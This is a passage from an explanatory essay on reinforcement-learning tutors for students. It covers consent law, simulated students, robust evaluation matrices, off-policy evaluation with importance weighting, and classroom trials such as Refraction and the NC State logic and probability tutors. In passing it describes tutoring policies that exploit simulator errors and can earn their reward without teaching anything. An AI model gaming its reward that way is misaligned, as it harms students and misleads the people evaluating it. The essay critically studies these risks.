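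In the EU, a company has to tell people what it does with their personal data, so it can't secretly train a tutor on identifiable pupils. But telling a pupil "we use your answers to improve our service" doesn't tell her that her next exercise is an experiment, and it is unclear how much more detail the law requires.

It is also unclear what should happen to a policy when a family withdraws. The company can delete the child's log, but the policy will still reflect her answers, along with those of thousands of other students. The EU's testing rules let participants demand the deletion of their personal data, but withdrawing does not affect what the company has already done, which suggests that it can keep the policy. FERPA has no specific rule about trained models. The Edmodo settlement concerned data that Edmodo should not have collected, so it does not settle what happens when a parent consents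 and later withdraws.

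## Training the tutor on simulated students

Training a tutor on simulated students requires no consent, and a badly chosen exercise harms no one. The developer can let the tutor explore for as long as necessary and give real students only the finished policy. The drawback is that the tutor learns what works on simulated students, even where real students differ.

### From a student model to a frozen policy

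The developer begins with a student model, a program that tracks what a simulated student knows, updates that record after each activity and produces her answers. Its numbers can come from logs of past students, from psychological theory or from guesswork. For a new course with no logs, *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* suggests that simulated data might supply the starting values.

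The tutor then practises by teaching one simulated student a whole course, updating its policy from the reward and moving on to another, who may know more or learn more slowly. The developer also compares settings, such as the algorithm, the reward and what the tutor records about each student, as Bassen and colleagues did before using their scheduler to teach anyone at Amazon. Computing is cheap enough to try many combinations. In *Building a Reinforcement Learning Environment from Limited Data* (2022), Maidment, Yu and colleagues trained and tested 7,087 policies for a robot on two $699 graphics cards.

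Finally, the developer tests the best policy on new simulated students and freezes it. The frozen tutor doesn't explore in the classroom, but it also can't correct itself, so it repeats its mistakes until somebody notices.

### Estimating what a student knows

The best-known student model is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the mid-1990s and which many commercial tutors still use. It treats a skill, such as adding fractions with different denominators, as something a student either has or lacks. Four probabilities describe everything else:

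| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Chance that a student has the skill at the start | 0.30 |
| Guess | Chance of a right answer without the skill | 0.20 |
| Slip | Chance of a wrong answer despite the skill | 0.10 |
| Learning | Chance that a student without the skill picks it up from one exercise | 0.20 |

A student can get her first exercise right by having the skill and not slipping, or by lacking it and guessing. The chance of a right answer is therefore

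0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41.

Suppose she does get it right. Students who have the skill account for 0.27 of that 0.41, so the chance that she is one of them is 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66. If she lacked the skill, she may have learned it from the exercise, which raises the estimate to

0.66 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.73.

If she had answered incorrectly, the same steps would have given 0.24. A second correct answer raises the estimate from 0.73 to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.99. Designers often let a student move on once the estimate passes 0.95, which here takes three correct answers in a row.

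The four numbers that a tutor uses to estimate what a real student knows from her answers can also be used to simulate students. The simulator gives the skill to three simulated students in ten, randomly draws an answer for each student, and then draws again to decide whether the exercise taught that student anything. Unlike a teacher, the developer can look up whether a simulated student has the skill, so the reward can be based on what the student knows and not just on a test score.

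In its basic form, the model leaves out forgetting, the same gap that left little reason for review in Hallmark's tutor. Its simulated students also never get bored or quit.

### When simulated students learn too easily

A wrong learning rate can teach a tutor to use the wrong activity. Suppose it has an hour for one skill and can fill it with practice problems of five minutes each or explanations of ten. In the simulator, a student who lacks the skill has a 20% chance of learning it from a problem and a 30% chance of learning it from an explanation. If 70% of students lack the skill at the start, the share who still lack it after an hour is

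- 0.70 × 0.80¹² = 5% with twelve problems
- 0.70 × 0.70⁶ = 8% with six explanations.

The tutor learns to set problems. Suppose that real students have only a 5% chance of learning the skill from each problem. After an hour of problems, 38% of them would still lack it, compared with 8% after an hour of explanations.

After a run of wrong answers, this tutor correctly lowers its estimate of what a student knows, but it still assigns another problem, because that is what it has learned to do for students who lack the skill. Training it on a million more simulated students would only reinforce the mistake.

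Such an error can easily get into a simulator. If the logs come from children who were also studying fractions in class at the time, the developer may credit the software's exercises with what the children learned from their teacher.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Every student model contains errors, and optimization tends to select policies that those errors make look better than they are. Suppose ten policies are equally good for real students, and the simulator's forecast for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point on a test. The policy with the highest forecast will, on average, look about 1.5 points better than it is. With a hundred policies, the gap grows to about 2.5 points. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than a hundred, so it often ends up with a policy that scores well only because of errors in the simulator.

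Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) warn in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* that simulations can overestimate new teaching methods in this way. One of their cases is a fractions tutor for fourth- and fifth-graders, for which they had logs from more than a thousand pupils and 155 activities to choose from. They fitted a student model to the logs, derived new policies from it, and used the same model to forecast how one of those policies would compare with a fixed curriculum that covered three topics and then returned to the first.

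*Where's The Reward?*, a set of talk slides by Doroudi, compares the forecast with the classroom result. On a 16-point test, the model predicted an average score of 9.1 with the new policy and 5.9 with the fixed curriculum. The real pupils averaged 4.9 and 5.5 respectively, and the difference was not significant.

The predicted advantage of 3.2 points was about 1.2 SD, eight times the gain in the Taipei trial. A forecast that large should make a developer suspicious when only the order of exercises has changed. But the model was nearly right about the fixed curriculum, so checking it against familiar teaching would have revealed little wrong. Its large error was in predicting results under the new policy, which no pupil had yet tried.

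Doroudi also describes a policy for a story-based learning game that looked much better than random choices in simulation but was not significantly better with real students.

### Testing a policy on several student models

Doroudi and colleagues responded with the robust evaluation matrix, a table with a row for each student model and a column for each policy. Each cell holds the policy's average result with students simulated by that model. A policy that performs best in every row doesn't depend on any single set of assumptions, but one that performs best only in the row of the model it came from has probably exploited that model's errors.

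For the fractions tutor, they added two models to the original one, which they called G-SCOPE. One was Bayesian knowledge tracing, and the other was deep knowledge tracing, a neural network that predicts a student's next answer from all her earlier ones. The slides give these average test scores:

| Who took the test | Fixed curriculum | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated students, G-SCOPE | 5.9 | 9.1 |
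| Simulated students, Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Simulated students, deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Real pupils | 5.5 | 4.9 |

With the second model, nearly all of the advantage disappears, and with the third, the new policy loses. A developer who had seen these rows beforehand would have had good reason not to use the policy. The neural network's predicted scores were the least accurate (9.9, when real pupils got 5.5), but it was the only model that ranked the two policies correctly. A model can therefore be useful for comparing policies even if its predicted scores are far from the real ones.

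The researchers built the matrix after the classroom trial had failed, so it was easy to find a model that would have predicted the failure. A second trial was a fairer test, because they used the matrix to choose the policy in advance. They chose a simple policy that set problems in order of how long they had taken earlier pupils, shortest first, and skipped any problem whose skills the pupil seemed to have mastered. The models predicted that it would beat the fixed curriculum by between 0.31 and 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

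In a trial with 220 pupils, the average was 7.97 points with the new policy and 8.12 with the fixed curriculum. If half the pupils were in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.7 points, so a gain of a full point is very unlikely, but a smaller gain or loss is possible.

The researchers found that the likely reasons were that these pupils differed from the ones in the logs and that the forecasts were wrong about how long problems would take. In the simulations, each problem took as long as it had taken earlier pupils. But those pupils had usually had a lot of practice before they reached the quick problems, which may be why they solved them quickly. The same problems took much longer when the new policy set them first. Every model in the matrix used times from the old logs, so adding more models of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

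The matrix did better in the 2017 paper's other case, a concept-learning task from earlier research in which students work out a rule from examples. The paper showed how the method could identify a policy likely to help with that task. Psychologists have well-developed models of that sort of learning, but not of learning a whole fractions curriculum.

### Simulating how students learn

Knowledge tracing describes how fast students improve but doesn't explain why. MacLellan's *Model Human Learners* uses a program that learns procedures from examples and practice. The program uses tutoring software as a student would, makes mistakes and revises its rules.

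MacLellan tested the program on two published experiments without giving it any of the human results. In one, pupils who practised one type of fraction problem at a time did better during practice, while those who switched between types did better on the test afterwards. The program showed the same pattern. A simulator that does this could reveal, before any child used the tutor, that a reward based on practice scores would favour the practice order that leads to lower test scores.

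The other experiment compared two designs of puzzle problems, and the program again predicted which would lead to fewer errors. It also suggested that a learner may pick up the wrong rule when an example fits several. For instance, the answer 4 could come from 7 − 3, 2 + 2 or 2 × 2.

This is encouraging evidence that a simulator can predict something it was not fitted to. But it comes from two experiments with known results, each comparing two conditions that people had designed. A tutor that searches through thousands of sequences would be much more likely to choose one that looks good only because of the simulator's errors.

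### Simulators built from little data, or none

Maidment and colleagues worked on Emma, a robot that students teach to solve ratio problems. They built their simulator from recordings of 28 undergraduates, who worked in 14 pairs for about half an hour each. Emma could reply with a question or a statement. The reward rose when the two students spoke equally often and used the same words, which the researchers took as signs of good collaboration.

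To simulate a conversation, Maidment and colleagues sorted the recorded sentences into 400 groups by meaning and counted how often one group followed another. After each of Emma's replies, the simulator generates plausible remarks between the students until one of them speaks to Emma again. The conversations became too random with far fewer groups, and would have repeated the recordings with too many.

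When Emma asked a question but the simulator has to estimate what would have happened after a statement, it uses the outcome from a similar moment. The original script mostly used questions and the learned policies mostly used statements, so the policies probably depend heavily on these substituted outcomes.

The results were mixed even in simulation. The best algorithm usually earned more reward than the script when the researchers tested it on several pairs left out of training, but when they left out one pair at a time, the typical policy from each of the three algorithms did slightly worse than the script. Running the simulator more times doesn't help, because all its data come from 14 pairs. The researchers had not yet tried the policies on students, and they hoped to use them with middle-schoolers, who may well talk to a robot differently from undergraduates.

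In *Online Reinforcement Learning-Based Pedagogical Planning for Narrative-Centered Learning Environments*, Fahid, Rowe and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for their simulated students' behavior instead of using student data. Their tutor is for Crystal Island, a game in which middle-school students investigate a disease outbreak. The simulated students mostly wander at random, but they react in set ways when the tutor intervenes, such as when it has a sick character mention a useful test. The tutor's reward is based on the game's score, which includes 500 points for the right diagnosis and a 100-point penalty for each wrong one.

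| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Written by hand as the best possible | 696 |
| Trained by trial and error in the simulator | 636 |
| Trained on the logs of 5,000 simulated students | 444 to 510 |
| Trained on the logs of 100 simulated students | 87 to 150 |
| Always intervene | −19 |
| Choose at random | −180 |
| Never intervene | −298 |

Simulators are appealing because policies trained on small logs did poorly in this comparison, and a classroom study has a couple of hundred students at most, according to Fahid and colleagues. But the simulated students used to test each policy followed the same rules as those used to train it. The result shows that the algorithm can discover rules the researchers wrote, which they already knew well enough to write a better policy by hand. It doesn't show whether real twelve-year-olds react to the hints in the same way, as the researchers acknowledge.

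A model based on limited data can still lead to a good tutor. In one field study, researchers used data from an earlier robot-tutoring study to model children's mastery and engagement, then used the model to decide what kind of help the robot should give and when. They tested this robot with fourth-graders doing long division over five sessions. These children learned significantly more than those whose robot chose its help by a fixed rule. Only 28 children took part, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The robot also had a much easier task than a tutor that orders 155 activities, because it only had to choose among a few kinds of help.

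### Students played by language models

Knowledge tracing can't simulate a conversation, so many developers of chatbot tutors prompt a language model to play the student. During training, the tutor and the simulated student exchange messages, and the tutor earns a reward for a good result, such as a student who can now solve the problem. In 2025, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a tutor with this kind of simulated student.

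In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated students resemble real ones. They used online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics problems. They kept 382 chats out of training, gave a model each of these conversations up to a certain point, and compared the student message it wrote next with what the real student had written.

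The study tried several ways of simulating students. The simplest was to tell GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to behave like a student. Another also gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the real student behaved in the same chat, so the model had advance information about the behavior it was meant to imitate. The last was to train a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on real students' messages and then train it further to prefer replies that scored well on the study's own measures.

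| Compared with the real student's message | GPT-4.1, simple prompt | GPT-4.1 with a summary of the chat | Small model trained on real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of message, such as an answer or a question | 50% | 51% | 68% |
| Right or wrong as the real student was | 59% | 68% | 58% |
| Same error, when the real student made one | 2% | 19% | 5% |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
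| Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Fit with the tutor's actual next message (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The small model did best on most measures, even though GPT-4.1 with the summary had information that no real simulator would have. Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics checked 190 of the students' turns, and their judgments broadly agreed with the automatic scores.

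The 2% is the most worrying figure for anyone training a tutor, because a good tutor has to recognize and respond to specific mistakes, such as adding the denominators. The prompted students seldom made the same mistake as the real student. Their better score for matching whether the real student was right or wrong is less impressive than it looks, because most real answers were correct and a model that nearly always answers correctly will often match. A tutor trained on such students could give useless hints and still be rewarded.

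The prompted students also asked for information too often, and too rarely wrote the brief acknowledgments and off-topic remarks that real students do. A tutor trained on them would get little practice with a child who types "ok" without having understood. The small model's messages were too short, averaging 2.3 words compared with 4.1 for real students. They also varied little from one simulated student to another, whereas some real students were talkative and others sounded helpless throughout.

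Matching one student's exact error is a harsh test. A simulator could be useful if its simulated class made the usual mistakes at the usual rates, even if it couldn't predict which student would make each one. Scarlatos and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score, since a real student might not give the same answer twice. But too many correct answers and too little variety also make the simulated class as a whole unrealistic.

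The study's simple prompt came from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with minimal changes. Their tutor may still teach well, and their simulated student may have behaved differently if another model played it. But success with this kind of simulated student is weak evidence that a tutor will help children. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough trials with real students before any AI teaching tool goes into wide use.

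### What a simulator can rule out

Simulation is more useful for rejecting tutoring policies than for approving them. If a tutor can't teach simulated students who follow simple, consistent rules, a school has little reason to try it on children, who don't follow such rules. Simulation can also show that an algorithm would need tens of thousands of students to improve, or that the tutor can earn its reward without teaching anything. These faults are common, and finding them in simulation spares real students much pointless exploration.

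A developer can use the robust evaluation matrix in the same way and drop any policy that does worse than baseline instruction under a credible student model. That rule would have stopped the first fractions policy and let the second through. The second brought no measurable benefit, but its pupils scored about as well as the others. Two trials, one of them judged in hindsight, are thin evidence that the matrix prevents harm, though its record at predicting gains in that tutor is worse.

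Testing a policy on simulated students cannot show that it is safe, however many students are simulated, because the test cannot detect a harm that the simulator leaves out. In the Crystal Island simulator, each student's motivation is set to high or low at the start and never changes. No policy can discourage these students, so a tutor trained on them cannot learn to avoid discouraging real ones, and a test on a million of them would find no discouragement. The first real class to use a frozen policy is therefore still testing it, even though the tutor has stopped experimenting.

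## Learning and testing policies from recorded data

Records of real students can show harms that nobody anticipated, such as lower scores or students quitting, whereas a simulated student gets discouraged only if somebody has programmed it to. A developer can train a new policy on these records and also use them to estimate how well the policy would have done with those students, even though it never taught them. Researchers call this kind of estimation *off-policy evaluation*.

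### Reweighting past students

Suppose an old tutor tossed a coin to choose between hint A and hint B, and a new policy would give hint A 80% of the time. The developer can imitate the new policy by counting some past students more heavily than others. A student's weight is the new policy's probability of giving her the hint she got, divided by the old tutor's probability of giving it. That makes 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for hint A and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for hint B. If 50 students got each hint, and 35 succeeded with A and 20 with B, the estimated success rate of the new policy is

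(35 × 1.6 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 64%.

Over a whole course, the ratios for a student's separate decisions multiply:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action taken / old tutor's probability of it)

estimate = sum of (weight × result) / number of students.

This is importance weighting, which most papers call importance sampling. It requires no theory of how students learn. It is also unbiased, meaning its errors would average to zero over many sets of records, as long as the old probabilities are right and the old tutor sometimes took every action the new policy might take.

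The estimate from a single set of records can still be wrong. Suppose the coin happened to give hint A to 60 students, of whom 42 succeeded, and hint B to 40, of whom 16 succeeded. The success rates are the same as before, but the formula now gives 73.6%, which can't be right because even hint A works only 70% of the time. The *weighted* variant divides by the sum of the weights (here 112) instead of the number of students, and gives 65.7%.

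The weighted variant's estimates vary less but are biased towards the old tutor's results. With a single record, for example, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that student's result, whatever the new policy would have done. The bias shrinks as records accumulate, and many researchers accept it. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) preferred the unbiased version because they considered bias unattractive when the stakes are high.

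Many old systems never stored the probabilities behind their choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that a developer can estimate them from the records. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the same records often gave smaller errors than the true ones. The uneven coin example shows why. Hint A went to 60% of students, so the estimated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the weights become 1.33 and 0.5, and the estimate returns to exactly 64%.

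### Why long courses defeat the method

This weighting becomes a problem when the tutor makes several decisions in a row. Suppose the old tutor chose at random among four actions at each of six steps, and the new policy always takes one particular action in each situation. A past student's record matches the new policy at any one step with probability 1/4, and at all six with probability 1/4⁶, or 1 in 4,096. Records that match at all six steps get a weight of 4,096, and all the others get zero.

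With 2,000 records, the average number of matches is 0.49. There is a 61% chance of no match at all, in which case the plain estimate is zero and the weighted one is undefined. If one student matches and scored 12 out of 20, the plain estimate is 4,096 × 12 / 2,000, or 24.6, which is above the maximum score. The weighted estimate is 12, which is a possible score but is based on one student. Each further step divides the average number of matches by four. Guo (2017) warns in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

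A refinement called per-decision importance sampling helps if rewards arrive during the course. The result of a first-week exercise can't depend on choices made in the third week, so a record can be used to estimate the first reward if it matches the policy being tested at the first step, as 500 of the 2,000 records do. If the only reward is the final exam, the refinement changes nothing, because every decision comes before the exam.

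The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted students who would give an estimate of the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For the 100 students who were split evenly between the two hints, the effective sample size is 74. If the new policy always gave hint A, it would be 50, since half the records would be useless. In the six-step course with one match, it is 1. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this number to set an upper limit on the likely error when comparing a new policy with the old one. By its formula, if results lie between 0 and 1, then 1,000 records with an effective sample size of 25 allow a typical error of up to about 0.2.

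A school should therefore ask for the effective sample size when a company says it has tested a policy on 100,000 past students. If each of those students went through six random choices among four actions, only about 24 of them provide direct evidence about the whole policy.

### Untried actions and hidden reasons

Weighting the data cannot make up for actions the old tutor never took. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, which used records from three learning platforms. They looked for policies that gave each student the hardest exercise she could still solve. To avoid the problem of long sequences, they judged each exercise only by the student's answer to it. In a 2009 data set from the homework platform ASSISTments, students of all abilities had received a similar, narrow range of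 difficulty. The records therefore gave little evidence of what harder or easier work would have done, and the best learned policies stayed close to the old one.

The same data set shows why real records are a useful check on a student model. The best policy according to a standard model of test answers set harder exercises. The model predicted that this policy would raise the reward by about a fifth, but the estimate from the reweighted records was a fall of about a sixth. In the other three data sets, the weighted estimates for the best policies were between 22% and 39% above the old system's. But the reward measured success on hard exercises, not learning, and Girard and colleagues did not try the policies in a classroom.

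Untried actions are more dangerous when a tutor learns from records than when a developer only evaluates a policy with them. A method like the reading-app owl's estimates the value of every action in every situation, including those that hardly occur in the records. Some of these estimates will be far too high, and the policy will tend to pick those actions because it chooses whichever has the highest estimate. A tutor training live would lower its estimate after trying the action and getting a poor result, but one training on old records never gets that correction.

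Conservative methods deal with this by keeping the policy close to the recorded behavior. The best known, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the records, as Islam (2026) explains in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a doctoral dissertation from North Carolina State University. Other methods drop the estimates and imitate what happened in successful sessions, much as Ruan and colleagues imitated earlier versions of their mathematics guide before freezing it. All of these methods lower the risk of a strange recommendation, but they also make the tutor unlikely to discover anything the old one didn't already do fairly often.

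A third difficulty arises when people made the recorded choices for reasons that weren't recorded. Suppose half the pupils in a class look lost, and the teacher shows a worked solution to 80% of those pupils and 20% of the others. Seeing the solution raises any pupil's score by 10 points. Without it, the lost pupils would score 40 and the others 70. Pupils who saw the solution then average 56 points and those who didn't average 64, so the solution seems to lower scores by 8 points. If the log doesn't show which pupils looked lost, neither importance weighting nor more records will correct this error.

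Girard and colleagues point out that students who choose their own exercises cause the same problem, because they may know things about their own understanding that the tutor can't see. Random choices avoid this because they don't depend on anything about the student, so the most useful records usually come from a tutor that chose exercises at random.

### From records to 2,000 players

Mandel and colleagues had records of this kind from Refraction, a game in which children split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. The game teaches seven concepts, such as halves, ninths and spatial reasoning, in sets of two to four levels. After an introduction, the program chose the next concept six times. It made these choices at random for 11,300 players over about six weeks on the educational website BrainPop.

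The choice was random, except that no concept could come up twice and an advanced level couldn't come before its tutorial. These rules left 560 possible orders, so there were about 20 players for each, before allowing for the many who quit early. That is far better than 2,000 records for 4,096 sequences, and it is the main reason importance weighting had a chance of working. Players also earned rewards along the way, one for each concept they finished after the first, so the researchers could use the per-decision version.

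The researchers compared about two dozen candidate policies on these records. The mix of players changes with the calendar (a school holiday brings in different children, for example), so they divided the records into five consecutive periods and tested each policy on a period it had not been trained on. The policies found by searching directly for the highest importance-weighted estimate did poorly in the unseen period, probably in part because they had exploited chance patterns in the training data, just as a policy can exploit errors in a simulator.

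The researchers then tried four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each. The adaptive policy that had looked best on the recorded data earned 32% more reward than either random choice or the order the game's designers had worked out and tested. The gain was 0.38 of a concept, or about one extra level. The best fixed order did not do significantly better than random choice, so adapting to the player seems to have mattered. As far as the researchers could tell, the policy mainly sent players to halves if they did well in the introduction, and to a spatial puzzle with no mathematics if they struggled.

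All four results fell within the ranges predicted from the records, but the ranges were wide enough to make this a fairly easy test. The choice of reward is a larger concern. The policy kept children playing, but Mandel and colleagues did not test what the children had learned. Finishing a set of levels takes some understanding, although many levels can be solved by trial and error.

### A logic tutor with and without explanations

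In *The Impact of Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning on Student Performance*, Sanz Ausin, Maniktala and colleagues measured test scores. Their tutor teaches undergraduates at North Carolina State to write logical proofs. Before each practice problem, a policy decides whether the student solves it or reads a worked example. They had records of 786 students from five semesters in which the tutor had made "random yet reasonable" choices. They trained twelve versions of a neural network on the records of 80% of the students, then picked one by applying per-decision importance sampling to the rest.

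That left data from about 157 students for choosing among twelve candidates. The course has at least 15 such decisions, so if a candidate always took its top-rated action, a random record would match it on every decision once in 32,768 times. The researchers eased the problem by using a statistical method to divide each student's final learning gain into rewards for individual steps. Even so, the later part of the course could have had little influence on which candidate was chosen, except by chance.

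In the autumn of 2018, 84 students used either the chosen learned policy or one designed by their instructor, which alternated problems and worked examples. Students averaged 48.6 on the final test with the learned policy and 54.0 with the instructor's, a difference that was not significant.

The next term, the researchers added a one-line explanation to each decision, such as "The AI agent thinks you should solve this problem yourself." This time the 30 students with the learned policy averaged 41.6 and the 23 with the instructor's policy averaged 29.4, a significant difference of 0.57 SD. Another 30 students, who chose for themselves, averaged 34.2, not significantly different from either group.

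Sanz Ausin and colleagues suggest that explanations help students accept the tutor's decisions. That is plausible, but no group that term had the learned policy without explanations, so the trial can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of having different students. The two terms clearly differed, since the average under the instructor's policy fell from 54.0 to 29.4. The result also only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Together, the two terms don't show that a policy learned from 786 records beats a simple rule of alternation.

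### 244 students against 2,716

Islam's dissertation includes a spring 2026 trial of two policies that learned from very different records. The trial used another North Carolina State tutor, which teaches probability. Students can solve a problem alone, study a worked example or solve the problem with the tutor. In two of the three groups, the student proposed one of these options, and the policy's choice replaced the student's if the two differed.

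One policy used conservative Q-learning on the records of 2,716 students from 13 semesters. The other learned by imitation from only 244 students, who had chosen for themselves how to work on each problem. Not all of them chose well, so the imitation gave more weight to those who had gained most between the tests before and after the course. For the third group, misleadingly called the "expert" baseline, the tutor picked at random among the three ways of working, which experts had designed.

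Of the 104 students who took part, the main analysis leaves out those with perfect scores on the first test. It also adds 11 students from the previous year to the baseline group, which would otherwise have had only 16.

| | Imitation of 244 students | Conservative Q-learning on 2,716 | Random choice ("expert") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analyzed | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Final test (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
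| Hours spent in the tutor | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Student's choice overruled | 28% | 67% | – |

After adjustment for the first test, the imitation policy did significantly better than both of the others. Its advantage over random choice is firmer, because it held on four of five measures of learning. Its advantage over the policy with more data held on only one, with p = 0.048. Islam used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would have given p of about 0.10. Tests for any difference among the three groups were not significant on any of the five measures.

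A few good records may be worth more than many ordinary ones, but this trial can't show it because the two policies also differed in their learning method. A fair test would have trained both methods on both sets of records. The imitation policy also had students solve problems alone 82% of the time, while conservative Q-learning gave them worked examples 77% of the time and never let them work together with the tutor. The trial may therefore have mostly compared solving problems with reading solutions. A rule that always told students to solve the problem themselves might have done as well as the imitation policy, without using any records.

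Solving problems also takes longer, and the imitation group spent over a third more time in the tutor than the conservative Q-learning group. Islam counts the extra time as a sign of engagement, but it could also explain the imitation group's higher scores. It can't explain their advantage over the random-choice group, which spent almost as long in the tutor.

The trial does show that more records do not guarantee a better policy. Each of the 2,716 students provided only one final gain score, which also depends on effort, sleep and luck. A method that has to work out which of a dozen decisions produced that score can go wrong even with thousands of students. Imitation avoids that calculation, but it copies choices that were made for reasons missing from the records. If confident students prefer to work alone and also learn the most, the policy will send unconfident students to work alone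 too. Still, the records from 244 students required no random assignment, and a single large school could collect that many in a few years.

### Choosing a policy for each new student

A policy that is best on average may be bad for some students, and an estimate for the whole population won't show this. In *Get a Head Start*, Gao, Yang and Chi (2024) tried to choose among four ready-made policies for each student as she arrived. They used the same probability tutor, with three policies learned from records and a fourth that experts designed.

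Their method groups past students by how they behaved at the start, such as how many hints they asked for. Within each group, it uses importance weighting to estimate which policy would improve most on the old one. A new student gets the policy that looks best for her group. The method sorted 1,148 students into four groups. Because the smallest had only 24 students, the researchers trained a neural network to generate artificial records for each group. Artificial records can smooth an estimate, but they add no information about choices that real students never faced.

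The trial with 140 students in the following semester tested the method only indirectly. For fairness, the researchers assigned the four policies at random, then looked at the students who happened to get the policy the method would have chosen for them. For the two large groups, which had 122 students in total, the method picked the same policy as the best of the standard methods, which choose one policy for everybody. Any advantage over those methods must therefore come from the two small groups, whose members either rushed through the problems or relied heavily on hints and still made many mistakes.

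Six students in the small groups received the policy chosen for their group and improved considerably. Seven received the policy that the standard methods selected, and on average they did worse after the course than before it. In their other paper on this trial, Gao and colleagues report that the method raised learning gains by 136% over the standard methods. That figure depends on 13 students, too few to justify adopting the method. The trial is more useful as a warning, because a policy that helped students overall may have harmed the weakest.

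Whether students differ enough to need different policies depends on the tutoring decision. Schmucker and colleagues used recorded data to learn which help to give students in science courses, and found that the help that was best overall was often best for individual students too.

Gao, Yang and Chi also found that, with the artificial records, most of the standard methods predicted results more accurately but still chose the same inferior policy. A developer mainly needs to know which policy is best, and estimates that are close for every policy can still rank them in the wrong order. At this university, experts also check each policy before any student uses it, and may catch a bad one that ranks well in the estimates.

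### Somebody was explored on first

The main objection to using recorded data is that it moves exploration to an earlier group of students rather than removing it. The Refraction policy depended on data from 11,300 children who got their levels in random order, more than five times as many as took part in the final test. The logic tutor depended on data from 786 students who were given problems or examples at random. Girard and colleagues, who aim to avoid experiments on students, end by asking the designers of tutoring systems to include deliberate exploration in their records.

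This exploration can still be milder than live training from a cold start, mainly because experts can restrict it in advance. Refraction never gave a child an advanced level before its tutorial. Within those limits, random order does not seem to have harmed the children, because the designers' order did no better in the later test. In Islam's trial, the students whose way of working was chosen at random also learned a significant amount. Neither result would apply to a tutor that taught a year of mathematics in random order.

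Choosing at random with fixed odds also prevents a tutor from adapting to a bad reward. A tutor learning live to choose between books and GPT Base, if rewarded for practice scores, would increasingly choose whichever raised them. From records of random choices between the two, a developer could see that the option with higher practice scores led to lower exam scores, and change the reward before training anything. She could then use the same records to test other policies. Testing two dozen policies on 500 new players each would have taken 12,000 players, about as many as the Refraction records did, but testing another two dozen would have taken 12,000 more.

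Unlike a bandit algorithm, random assignment at fixed odds keeps giving students the weaker option after the results have made clear which option is weaker, so data collection needs a date or a result at which it stops. A developer who keeps choosing at random because more data might be useful someday exposes students to worse teaching for no definite purpose.

How random the choices need to be depends on what the school wants to find out. In the earlier course with six steps and four actions, the tutor could follow the teacher's plan 85% of the time at each step and try each of the other three actions 5% of the time. It would then depart from the plan an average of 0.9 times per student, compared with 4.5 times under purely random choice, and 38% of students would get the teacher's plan from beginning to end.

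These gentler records are also much more informative about small improvements. If a new policy differs from the plan at one step, about 44 of 2,000 records will match it completely, compared with 0.49 under random choice. With 44 students, the margin of error is still about 0.3 SD, so the school would need many more to detect a modest gain. If the new policy differs from the plan at three steps, the expected number of matches falls to 0.15, fewer than under random choice. A school can therefore use such records to improve a good plan one step at a time, but not to find out whether a very different course would be better.

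## Limiting what the tutor may try on a live student

It is hard to avoid having the tutor learn some things from live students, because a new exercise has no records and simulated students can't show whether real ones will find it confusing. A school can reduce the risk by restricting what the tutor may choose, or by limiting how far its results may fall below those of baseline instruction.

### Approved menus

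The simplest restriction is to limit the tutor to a short list of options, each of which a teacher would be willing to give the pupil at that moment. The owl's three responses to a mistake were such a list. Shen (2019), in *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, used an even shorter list in a university logic tutor, with only two options, a problem to solve or a worked example. Every student covered equivalent content, so no choice could make anyone miss a topic.

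The difference between the best and worst items on the list limits both how much a student can lose from one choice and how much she can gain. Shen found that learned policies helped some students significantly more than random choices did, while others learned well under any policy. Exploration did little harm to the second group, but there was also little to learn from it.

A menu requires a teacher's time but no data, and the tutor learns faster because it has fewer options to compare. At 160 students per option, comparing three hints takes 480 students and comparing ten takes 1,600. But the tutor can't discover anything that isn't on the menu, and experts sometimes approve a harmful item, as they did with one of the hints about cell membranes.

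A menu should also limit repetition, for example to two worked examples in succession. A worked example may help after one mistake but be a poor response to twenty in a row. Without a limit, a tutor could show one after every mistake for a month while choosing only from its menu.

### Locking exercises until the pupil is ready

Where topics build on one another, the menu has to change as the pupil learns. The method in *MC-CPO*, by Olukola and Rahimi, makes a concept available only when the pupil seems to have mastered everything it depends on:

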